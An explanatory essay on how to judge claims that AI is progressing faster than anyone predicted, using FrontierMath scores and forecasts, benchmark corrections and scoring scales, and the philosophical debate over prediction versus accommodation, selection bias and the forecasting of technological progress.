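# Judging claims of fast AI progress that nobody predicted: forecasts, benchmarks and falsifiability

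## What it means to say that AI is advancing fast

People follow progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through tests that give each new system the same tasks as its predecessors, and through written forecasts of what the next systems will do. Over the last two years many results have exceeded the forecasts, and "nobody predicted this" has become a common argument that AI is advancing fast. People also use it to judge how soon AI will match human experts and whose opinion on that question to trust.

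"Fast" can mean several things. AI may have reached some mark sooner than people forecast. It may be improving more each year than it used to. Or an advance may have covered a good part of the distance to some goal, such as doing a research mathematician's job. One of these claims can easily be true without the others. AI can reach a mark sooner than forecast while improving at its usual rate and remaining far from the goal.

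When AI advances faster than someone forecast, the forecast may have been poor, so the miss alone doesn't show that progress was fast.

### One benchmark and two forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. FrontierMath, built by the research group Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI, is a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them unpublished. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. The AI system submits a short program that returns its answer, and the answer earns one point or none. Most of the problems are in the base set, Tiers 1–3. The scores below are for that set unless the text mentions Tier 4, which is smaller and harder. In November 2024 the best models solved about 2%.

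An advance forecast is a prediction of a result by a given date, with a way to check it, recorded before anyone knows the result. For *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) asked people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 to predict the best score that AI would reach on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. The whole survey drew 421 respondents, and the median answer to this question was 40%. Resolution, the settling of a forecasting question by its stated criteria, came a year later. Epoch AI reported a best score of 40.7%.

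The median forecast of 40% was accurate, but it combined two groups that missed in opposite directions. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported a score of about 25%. The median forecast among people who had answered before the announcement was roughly 30 points below the eventual result, and o3 passed it before the year ended. The median among those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. Epoch AI's reviewer of the survey had expected a score clearly above 50%, and by that forecast AI progress in 2025 was slow.

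Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, erred in the other direction by underestimating progress. In August 2025, Todd joined the forecasting panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) and forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports these results and evaluates many other forecasters.

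Todd attributes the miss partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between that pace and the older, slower one, but the faster pace continued. AI therefore advanced much faster than Todd forecast, though to a large extent at about its recent pace. Todd also admits to giving too little weight to a further speed-up, so some of the gap may reflect a real change of pace, but the missed forecast alone doesn't show how much.

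### Whether the forecasts concerned the same test

The survey result and the 94% both come from FrontierMath, but from different versions of its problems. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark, having found errors in 42% of the problems. In the base set it corrected 123 problems and removed 5. Correct answers were marked wrong where the answer key was wrong, so the corrections raised scores with no change in the models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported similar rankings, with scores "higher across the board".

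In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The December 2025 score of 40.7% comes from the old problems, but the September 2026 score of 94% almost certainly comes from the new ones, because a score that high was hardly possible before.

Scores from models tested on both versions indicate roughly how much the corrections raised results. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored about 40% on the old problems, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page now lists 67% for it on what appears to be the corrected base set. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4% on the old set, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, and about 88% on the new one, according to a leaderboard figure in Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). If the GPT-5.2 figures are right, about half of the rise from 40% to 94%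 came from better models and half from correcting the test.

Todd's forecast was still far too cautious, because models passed 32% on the old problems a full year before the date Todd had in mind. But "94% against 32%" overstates the miss, since it compares a score on one test with a forecast about another. Comparing the gains is fairer. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored between 25% and 29% in Epoch AI's runs on the old problems, depending on the settings, so Todd was expecting a gain of only a few points in sixteen months. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro* page lists a score of 55% for the same GPT-5 on what appears to be the corrected set. Going from there to 94% is a gain of 39 points in thirteen months.

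The way the test was run also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI ran o3 itself on a set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI's later runs used 290. In November 2025 Epoch AI also let models use ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on each problem, which raised GPT-5's score by about 4 points. Scores can vary far more than that depending on who runs the test. The essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses one such gap, in which OpenAI reported that its small model o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems, while Epoch AI measured 11% with its own set-up.

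People who write forecasting questions try to decide beforehand whether a revised benchmark will count, and their rules differ. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, one question asks whether any model will exceed 80% on FrontierMath before 2027, and its rules count only the original benchmark. Another Manifold question, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, also accepts an updated version of comparable difficulty. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected base set in June 2026, but 80% on the original was probably out of reach for any honest solver. Someone who forecast "above 80% in 2026" was therefore right under the second rule and, on a strict reading of the first, is likely to be wrong.

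### Starting points and scales

Even on the same test, the measured speed of progress depends on the starting score. Respondents who took the survey in its first weeks saw a best score of 2%. Binksmith and colleagues later raised that figure to 24% to account for o3. This was their best guess, because OpenAI's reported run may have cost more than their rules allowed. Epoch AI later ran its own test of o3 and got at most 18.7%. The rise over 2025 was therefore 39 points if measured from 2%, 17 from 24%, or 22 from 18.7%.

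How fast AI seems to be advancing also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the step from 2% to 4% is a fifth the size of the step from 10% to 20%. Todd came to think this was a mistake and that the two steps are equal, since each is a doubling. A closely related scale uses odds, the number of right answers for every wrong one. If a system solves a share *p* of the problems, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). At 20% the odds are 0.25, or one right answer for every four wrong.

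Odds suit benchmarks because scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as few unsolved problems remain. If the curve is a logistic function, the standard mathematical form of that shape, the odds multiply by the same factor every year. Odds then show steady progress, while percentage points would show progress speeding up and then slowing down.

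| Step | Gain in percentage points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 2025, starting from 2% | 38.7 | 34 |
| 2025, starting from Epoch AI's 18.7% for o3 | 22.0 | 3.0 |
| 2025, starting from 24% for o3 | 16.7 | 2.2 |
| December 2025 to September 2026, across both versions (40.7% to 94%) | 53.3 | 23 |
| December 2025 to September 2026, corrected problems only (67% to 94%) | 27 | 7.7 |

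Whether the table shows AI progress speeding up depends on the starting point. If 2025 began at 24%, the odds roughly doubled that year and grew nearly eightfold in the next nine months, which is an acceleration. If it began at 2%, the odds grew 34-fold in 2025, and 2026 was a slowdown. The choice between the two depends on whether OpenAI's o3 model, announced in late December 2024, counts as progress in 2024 or 2025.

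Odds can also mislead, because they magnify small differences near 0% and 100%. On a few hundred problems, a score of 2% is only a handful of right answers, so two or three lucky ones would change the starting odds a great deal. A score of 94% on the 285 private problems of the corrected base set leaves about 17 wrong answers. Getting half of those right would roughly double the odds, and so would finding that half were marking errors. A single benchmark is therefore a poor way to compare progress from one year to another, which is why Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI calculates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on this index since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

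### Distance to a goal

A large gain in a benchmark score does not necessarily mean that models can solve new problems. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), the best single run on FrontierMath as of October 2025 had solved 29% of the problems, but 57% had been solved at least once by some model. The best score could therefore have risen from 29% to 57% without any model solving a problem that no model had solved before. Epoch AI distinguishes such a gain in reliability, which is still valuable, from the gain in ability that newly solved problems would show.

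Models can also reach some right answers with less mathematics than the problem writers intended, sometimes by guessing from an informal argument. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem for which the model seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's writer had not known about the preprint.

How fast AI is advancing also depends on the goal. FrontierMath problems have known answers, unlike research problems. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro held the record on the base set, at 50%, but solved none of the problems in a companion collection, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which no mathematician has solved either. Anyone whose goal was new mathematics could fairly have said that the higher scores had not led to any. But according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, by July 2026 AI systems had made significant contributions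 to research mathematics on their own, including on the unit distance problem in geometry. By Todd's account, they had solved hundreds of important open problems by October. It would have been hard to predict this from the climb from 29% to 50%.

### Unforecast and unforeseeable

A result is unforecast if nobody predicted it on record, and unforeseeable if nobody could have predicted it from the evidence available at the time. People who say no one saw a result coming have usually checked that some group of forecasters missed it, and then talk as though no one could have done better.

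The FrontierMath scores of 2026 were not even unforecast. In Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, at a time when 2025 was still a live possibility, traders gave 2026 a 41% chance of being the year, more than any other. Epoch AI's own projection in October 2025 put a score of 70% in the first half of 2026, and the 57% of problems that models had already solved at least once made that believable. (On the corrected problems the projection came true. On the old ones GPT-5.5 Pro was still at 52.4% in April.)

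The o3 result has a better claim to being unforeseeable. Within weeks of the benchmark's publication, the best reported score rose from 2% to about 25%, higher than the median early respondent had expected by the end of the following year. But OpenAI's researchers knew their result before they announced it, so "unforeseeable" here can only mean unforeseeable to people outside the company.

Calling a result unforeseeable is an after-the-fact judgement, an assessment of how large or surprising a result was, made once the result is known. Whoever makes it has to work out what the evidence supported at the time, while already knowing the outcome. Epoch AI's reviewer did this when looking back at the 40.7% and concluding that even a forecast of 75% would not have been unreasonable. Someone who forecasts in advance avoids this difficulty by committing to a number first. Philosophers still dispute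 whether a result counts for more as evidence if it was predicted in advance.

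## Whether a result counts for more when someone predicted it

Suppose two financial advisers have different theories of what moves prices, and both fit the last five years equally well. One adviser published their theory before the five years began, and the other wrote theirs afterwards. Most people would rather hire the first. Barnes opens *The Paradox of Predictivism* (2008) with this case to introduce predictivism, the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it. Philosophers use "accommodation" for building or adjusting a theory to fit known results, as the second adviser did.

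Predictivism seems less obvious when the two theories are identical. If the first adviser's copy still deserves more belief, then how well evidence supports a theory depends on the biography of the person who thought of it. Many philosophers reject predictivism for this reason, according to Barnes. Scientists seldom know what a colleague had in mind while building a theory, and they seem able to judge the theory anyway. It would be just as odd if a score of 94% on FrontierMath were stronger evidence about the pace of AI progress because somebody had guessed it in 2024.

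The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) distinguishes strong from weak predictivism. Strong predictivists hold that prediction is better in itself, while weak predictivists hold that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as a theorist with a good method. Few people oppose the weak version, so much of the dispute is about what successful prediction is a sign of, and whether people can check for that directly.

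Most philosophers have also given up the idea that the date of a prediction matters in itself. As they use the word, a theory can "predict" a fact that everyone already knew, provided the theorist did not use the fact to build the theory. But Douglas and Magnus point out in *State of the field* (2013) that dates are much easier to check than intentions. Anyone can look up when a forecaster published a forecast about AI, but not which results the forecaster was trying to match.

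### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

The dispute began with theories about things no one could observe, such as particles of light or a fluid in the nerves. Critics objected that a clever author could adjust such a theory to fit anything. The English philosopher William Whewell, in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1847), answered that a good hypothesis must also "foretel phenomena which have not been observed". When it does, he wrote, the agreement "cannot be the work of chance", and the hypothesis must contain a large portion of truth.

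A famous success of this kind came in 1819, when the French physicist Augustin Fresnel entered a competition with an essay arguing that light is a wave. One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. This seemed absurd, but another physicist, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot.

John Stuart Mill wrote that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar". He argued that if light resembles waves in an elastic fluid closely enough to have suggested the wave theory, one more resemblance is no great surprise. Whewell compared the scientist to someone who copies a long inscription and correctly guesses the last six letters while they are still covered. Such a person, he argued, must have understood the inscription. Mill replied that a reader who makes sense of all the visible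 letters already has strong evidence for that reading. The hidden letters add little, because even a mistaken reading that fitted everything visible would probably fit them too.

Mill had a point about the wave theory, since physicists kept the waves but later gave up the ether, the elastic fluid that was supposed to carry them. One of Whewell's own examples was wrong in a similar way. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses correctly even though they thought the planets moved on circles upon circles around the earth. A successful prediction therefore shows that something in the reasoning was right, but not which part. Someone who correctly forecasts an AI score may have understood why models improve, or may only have assumed that last year's gains would continue.

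John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, went further than Mill and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Keynes was answering the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who had taken the first five poets in a biographical dictionary and found a numerical rule in their ages at death. Peirce reasoned that any handful of things has something in common, so cases cannot support a generalisation that they suggested. Keynes also discusses the chemist Lyon Playfair, who noticed that the specific gravities of diamond, graphite and charcoal are roughly the square root, cube root and fourth root of 12, the atomic weight of carbon. Playfair thought other elements would probably follow the rule.

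Keynes agreed that these arguments are bad, but he thought the problem was that the rules rest on very few cases and connect with nothing else that anyone knows, not that someone looked at the figures first. If Peirce had guessed the rule about poets for no reason before opening the dictionary, the lucky fit would have added no support. People who propose a theory in advance usually have a reason for it, and Keynes thought that this reason and the cases together fully explain why we trust them more.

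Keynes also considered the opposite worry, that people who already hold a theory when they come to the statistics will be tempted to "cook" them. He wrote that this matters only "when the impartiality of an investigator is in doubt". For claims about AI, it often is in doubt, because many of the people who choose which results to publicise work for the companies that produced them, or have a reputation to protect as a prophet or a sceptic.

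### Risky predictions and adjusted theories

Karl Popper cared more about whether a theory could have failed than about how much a success proves. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), he recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler immediately used the theory to explain the case, though he had not seen the child.

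Popper came to think that Adler's theory could explain any behaviour. He gave the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men feel inferior, and the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Followers of Freud could explain the two men just as easily. Popper decided that the weakness of these theories was the very thing that impressed their admirers, that they always fitted.

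Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, and in 1919 Arthur Eddington organised observations during an eclipse to measure the effect. If the stars had not appeared to shift, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper called a claim falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. He held that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who had never heard of the theory would have expected to fail.

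The exact figure mattered too, because on some assumptions older physics already implied about half of the bending of light, as Popper admits in a footnote. Likewise, a forecast that "AI will keep improving" is much weaker than one that a model will score above 80% on a given set of problems by a given date. Hardly anyone expects AI to get worse, so the vague forecast can come true on almost any view.

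Popper's rule is less helpful for deciding how far a result should change anyone's mind. He denied that evidence can ever make a theory probable. In his view, a theory that survives a test has just not failed yet, and he never managed to explain why anyone should rely on such a theory. Falsifiability also depends on what a claim rules out, regardless of when someone makes it. People on several sides of the debate about AI accuse each other of holding views that no result could refute, and the charge would be just as serious if none of them had ever made a forecast.

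Scientists often keep a theory after a failed prediction, and they are often right to. Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's approach, therefore judged whole research programmes. Scientists in a programme keep a "hard core" of central claims and adjust a "protective belt" of other assumptions when results go against them. The programme is progressive if the adjusted versions lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only absorb what has already happened. Lakatos writes in *Science as Successful Prediction* that a new theory is acceptable only if it leads to the discovery of novel facts. LSE's *science and pseudoscience overview and transcript* gives the return of Halley's comet as one of his examples.

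Suppose someone expected AI progress to level off in 2025, and explains the year's high benchmark scores by saying that test questions had leaked into the training data. In Lakatos's terms, this is an adjustment to the protective belt. It is progressive if the person also predicts that the same models will do badly on fresh questions, and they do. It is degenerating if the leak never explains anything beyond the original scores. One such episode settles little, because Lakatos compared programmes over the long run and gave no way to weigh a single result.

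It is also unclear how much scientists have cared about prediction. The historian Stephen Brush argues that physicists gave general relativity no extra credit for predicting the bending of starlight before it was observed. Douglas and Magnus note that in many of the famous cases, a theory both made striking predictions and elegantly explained known facts, so historians struggle to tell which persuaded people.

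### When fitted evidence is good evidence

Popper and Lakatos both held that a theory gets no support from evidence that its author built it to fit. The philosopher Ronald Giere gave the usual argument for this, which is that facts used to build a theory never had a chance of refuting it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample from Colin Howson. An urn contains black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ticket, notes its colour and puts it back, 1,000 times. If 300 of the draws are black, the person then proposes that 30% of the tickets are black, give or take three percentage points. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though the person derived it entirely from them.

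Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, sums up Giere's argument as the claim that a theory built to fit the facts will fit them "no matter what". She points out that this can mean either that the theory will fit whatever the facts are, or that it will fit whether or not it is true. Suppose a teacher averages the exam scores of a class and announces the result as the class average. The announced figure was bound to fit whatever the scores were, but a wrong average would not have matched them. In Mayo's terms, the figure has passed a severe test, one that a claim would probably fail if it were false.

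An ordinary measurement can be good evidence even if nobody predicted it. The best score on FrontierMath in 2025 was 40.7%, and that score is good evidence of how many of the problems the model solved, whether or not Epoch AI predicted it.

But the urn is a very favourable case. Everyone accepts that the draws are random and that the proportion of black tickets stays the same, so the data are needed only to estimate one number. John Worrall's account of fitted evidence explains why these shared assumptions matter. Physicists can shine sodium light through two slits and calculate its wavelength from the resulting pattern of bright and dark bands. The pattern supports the claim that sodium light is a wave of that length only for people who have other reasons to think that light is a wave, and the calculation gives them no new reason to think so.

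In the same way, an analyst can fit a yearly growth rate to past AI scores. If growth is steady, the fit shows how fast it is. But choosing the best-fitting rate does not test whether growth is steady, and a forecast depends on that.

### Ninety-nine coin flips

Patrick Maher's thought experiment makes the best-known case that prediction matters. A coin is flipped 99 times and lands in an irregular sequence of heads and tails. One person watches, writes down the 99 results, and adds that the next flip will be heads. Another person wrote down the same list of 100 outcomes before the first flip and has been right 99 times so far. Nearly everyone would trust the second person about the next flip but not the first, even though their lists and the evidence are identical.

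Maher argues that the 99 successes are evidence about the predictor's method. Someone who was guessing would have one chance in 2<sup>99</sup>, or about one in 600 billion billion billion, of getting them all right. Even someone who had thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that the predictor had a reliable method would now be practically certain of it. The observer's list isn't evidence of a reliable method, because anybody can copy down results.

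This also weakens Keynes's point about lucky guesses. He was right that a mere guess gains nothing from being made before the result is known. But we often don't know whether a forecaster is guessing, and a long run of successes is a good way to find out.

Marc Lange replied by changing the sequence. Suppose the 99 flips had strictly alternated between tails and heads. The observer and the predictor would then both expect the alternation to continue, and we would trust the observer about as much as the predictor, even though the observer only accommodated the flips.

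Lange concluded that what matters is whether the parts of a theory are connected. An irregular list of 100 coin flips looks like 100 separate claims, so being right about 99 of them gives us no reason to trust the last. If somebody predicted those 99, we start to suspect a hidden connection. We don't need a prediction when the flips alternate between heads and tails, because everyone can already see the connection.

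Someone explaining AI progress after the event might give separate reasons why models got good at mathematics, got good at programming, and stayed bad at some third task. Those reasons give little guidance about a fourth task. Other explanations give a single cause for all three results. If that cause clearly applies to the fourth task too, it matters much less that the author thought of it after seeing the results.

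Maher's argument also assumes that we did not go looking for the successful predictor. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin flips, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. Someone who hears only about that person's guesses will think they came from a reliable method. The same can happen when people search past forecasts after a big AI result to find someone who predicted it.

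### Fitting too closely

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober offer another reason to prefer predictions. Real data contain errors, so a good theory should not fit the data perfectly. A curve with enough adjustable parts can pass through every point on a graph, but it gives poor predictions because it follows the errors along with the pattern, a problem called overfitting.

Their example has two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers after seeing all the data. If we know nothing else about the theories, we should prefer Penny's, since her success suggests that she did not overfit.

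If we can inspect the theories, though, we may be able to check for overfitting directly. Hitchcock and Sober use a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

The first term measures how well the model fits, and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. With natural logarithms, an extra parameter is worth adding only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable. Hitchcock and Sober argue that once we have this score for both theories, it no longer matters who predicted what.

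Douglas and Magnus reply that prediction is still necessary, partly because the formula holds only under certain assumptions and partly because scientists rarely state their theories in full. Most views about AI are incomplete in this way. The claim that "progress will slow once the easy gains run out" has no definite number of parameters, and its author can decide afterwards which gains were easy. No one can calculate a penalty for that flexibility, but a reader can still ask the author for a forecast.

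Overfitting is also a familiar problem in AI systems. Douglas and Magnus describe a neural network that learns to tell rocks from mines by their sonar echoes. If the network has too much internal structure, it can effectively memorise every training example and then fail on new ones. Its builders check for this by testing it on echoes that were not in the training set.

Peter Lipton made the related point that people who force a theory to fit a known result are often the last to notice how forced it is. In the eighteenth century, for example, chemists thought that burning substances released something called phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burned, a few chemists proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. A scientist who predicts a result before knowing it has had no reason to force the theory to fit it.

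### One test and twenty tests

A result doesn't necessarily show a great deal just because nobody predicted it, though people who say that nobody predicted a result often assume it does. Keynes explained that when there are very many possibilities, each is improbable beforehand, and one of them has to happen. For example, the exact order of a shuffled pack of cards shows nothing about the shuffler, even though nobody predicted it.

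A result supports one hypothesis over a rival only if it is more probable under that hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable it is. Multiplying the odds someone gave the hypothesis before the result by this ratio gives the odds they should give it afterwards.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI progress is either fast or slow, and that AI will pass a certain test within a year with probability 0.6 if progress is fast and 0.1 if it is slow. Someone names the test in advance and AI passes it. The likelihood ratio in favour of fast progress is 0.6/0.1, or 6, so a person who thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of fast progress at 86%. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, which favours slow progress by a little over 2 to 1.

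Suppose instead that there are 20 such tests, all independent, and that the only news is that AI passed at least one of them. If progress is fast, this was practically certain. If progress is slow, its probability was 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.14, which would raise a person's credence in fast progress from 50% to 53%. The AI system may have passed the same test as before, but this time someone could choose which test to talk about after seeing the results.

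If a report instead covers all 20 tests, and AI passed 12 and failed 8, the likelihood ratio is 6<sup>12</sup> × (0.4/0.9)<sup>8</sup>, or about 3.3 million in favour of fast progress. This is true even if nobody predicted the results. The ratio is the same if someone compiles the report a year later, provided that they include every test and did not choose the 20 by their results.

| What people learn | Likelihood ratio, fast to slow |
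|---|---|
| AI passed the one test named in advance | 6 |
| AI failed the one test named in advance | 0.44 |
| AI passed at least 1 of 20 tests | 1.14 |
| AI passed at least 5 of 20 tests | 23 |
| AI passed exactly 5 of 20 tests and failed 15 | 0.04 |
| AI passed exactly 12 of 20 tests and failed 8 | 3.3 million |

The rows with five passes, all of them real, are closest to an ordinary argument about AI, in which someone lists a handful of impressive results. A listener who treats them as five tests named in advance will multiply five 6s together and get odds of 7,776 to 1 in favour of fast progress. A listener who knows only that AI passed at least five of 20 tests should get 23 to 1. If the other 15 tests were all failures, the complete record favours *slow* progress by about 25 to 1, because fast progress should have produced around 12 passes.

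Sceptics can make the same mistake with failures. On either view AI was almost certain to fail at least one of the 20 tests, so one embarrassing failure, picked out afterwards, shows almost nothing about the pace of progress.

Mayo uses a real case of this kind, which the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1959. Researchers had compared a large number of infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and had found several high correlations. With so many comparisons, some high correlations were likely to turn up by chance. Mayo concludes that a hypothesis picked out of the results in this way has not passed a severe test. In the example of the 20 tests, if progress were slow, AI would have only a 10% chance of passing a test named in advance, which makes that test fairly severe, but an 88% chance of passing at least one of the 20.

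Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo changes the meaning of severity from one example to the other. With the class average, she asks whether that particular figure could have fitted the scores if it were wrong. With the infants, she seems to ask whether the researchers' procedure would have found some correlation even if none were real. Mayo answers that both questions come from a single idea. The likelihood ratio partly avoids this difficulty, because we can apply it to the whole report, including how the reporter chose what to include.

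### What a full report cannot fix

Selection is almost the whole problem, so a complete report would almost solve it. The example slightly overstates this, because the figure of 3.3 million depends on some generous assumptions.

This reasoning depends on knowing what the 20 tests were. That is easy with a benchmark, because the developers choose the problems before the models attempt them. But there is no such list of everything that AI might have achieved in a year. Someone who compiles 20 "major challenges" in December will remember the ones that made the news, so the list reintroduces the selection bias.

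Multiplying also assumes that the tests are independent. AI tests are not, because a model that gets better at reasoning tends to improve on many of them together. If AI always passed all 20 or failed all 20, twenty passes would be no more evidence than one, and the ratio would be 6 again. The true ratio is somewhere between 6 and the enormous figures that multiplying gives, and it is hard to say where.

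The probabilities should also be the ones that each view implied before the result, and people who already know the result can easily get them wrong. If someone decides after a pass that it was only 1% likely under slow progress, instead of 10%, the ratio rises from 6 to 60. If a believer in slow progress decides that the test was easy and a pass was always 50% likely, the ratio falls to 1.2. Neither person has left out any results. An advance forecast fixes these numbers before anyone knows which ones will be convenient, and this seems to be its main advantage over a complete report written later.

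Someone can also tailor a theory to a complete report. After seeing 12 passes and 8 failures, they might propose that progress was bound to be fast in exactly those 12 areas and slow in the other 8. This theory makes the results certain, while the plain view that progress is fast gave that exact pattern a probability of about 1 in 700,000, so the tailored theory fits about 700,000 times better. But there are 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) possible patterns, each with an equally good tailored theory. If all these theories together start with as much credibility as the plain view, the one that fits starts with about a millionth of that. The plain view is still more probable, by roughly 1.5 to 1.

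Keynes and Howson gave this explanation. The tailored theory does badly because there was so little reason to believe it beforehand, which one can work out without knowing when its author thought of it. Lange's complaint also applies, since the theory gives no guidance about a twenty-first test. In practice, people seldom count the other theories an author could have proposed, so they underestimate how easy it was to fit the results. Asking for a forecast about the next test is quicker than counting those alternatives.

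Advance forecasts can also mislead. Someone can make 20 and later mention only the one that came true, which is the selection problem again. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly collects the evidence, fits a theory to it, and then announces a "prediction" she already knows will succeed. An AI company that forecasts its next model's score may already know the score, as OpenAI's researchers would have known o3's in the weeks before they announced it.

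The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues that accommodation can be safer than prediction, because people who have made a public prediction have a motive to manipulate the data to make it come true, whereas people who fit a theory to existing data had no prediction to protect when they collected them. This seems a real worry when a company both announces a target and runs the test, but a much smaller one when forecasters have no control over the result and publish all their forecasts, including the ones that failed.

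## How far new technology can be predicted at all

The fact that nobody predicted AI's results is evidence of fast progress only if somebody could have predicted them. If nobody can foresee inventions, new ones will arrive without a forecast whether progress is fast or slow.

### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

Popper gave the best-known argument that nobody can, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking what he called historicism, the view that scientific laws allow us to predict the course of history, as Marxists thought they could predict the fall of capitalism. The core of the argument is short:

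1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper thought the claim about scientific knowledge was convincing in itself. He wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", a sentence quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?* For example, someone who had worked out in 1957 exactly how the internet would operate would have made the discovery then. The journalist Samuel Brittan later wrote that Popper's book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

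Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows it now, but that doesn't show that there will be any. Similarly, students can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but that doesn't show that their exam contains such questions. The article still treats many unforeseen discoveries as likely, based on historical evidence rather than logic.

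That bet seems safe, so the objection makes little practical difference. More importantly, people can know something about a discovery without being able to make it. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. A forecaster can likewise predict that solar panels will be 10% cheaper next year without knowing which change in the factory will lower the price. Popper's argument rules out forecasting what a discovery contains, but it leaves open whether anyone can forecast how quickly discoveries will improve a product, which people can check against past prices.

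### Forecasting the rate without the content

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, power sources, DNA sequencing, milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they forecast later costs using only six years of cost data, then compared the forecasts with what happened, a method called back-testing. They moved the six-year window through the records to produce 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

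Their model is a noisy version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If *y* is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

*y*<sub>*t*</sub> = *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *μ* + *n*<sub>*t*</sub>

where *μ* is the usual yearly change and *n* is a random shock. The forecaster estimates *μ* from past years and assumes it will continue. The rates differ enormously: transistors became about 39% cheaper each year, solar modules about 10% and milk about 2%.

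The model also implies how wrong the forecasts should be. In its simplest form, the expected squared error is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the size of a typical yearly shock, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used. The *τ* term comes from new shocks piling up. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the trend, and it dominates when the record is short. For a forecast ten years ahead from five yearly changes, the two terms are 10 and 20.

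The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the formula matched the errors well for forecasts one to twenty years ahead. Using longer records, of up to 16 yearly changes, also reduced the errors about as much as it should if each technology's rate of change is stable.

But a stable rate leaves a wide range of outcomes. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes to work from, and their formula gives a middle forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13. They estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

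The test also makes extrapolating trends look more reliable than it is in practice. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1950s could not have known to drop it, and for decades experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. So the results show how well trends continue among technologies that turned out to improve, and predicting those trends is easier than picking the technologies in advance.

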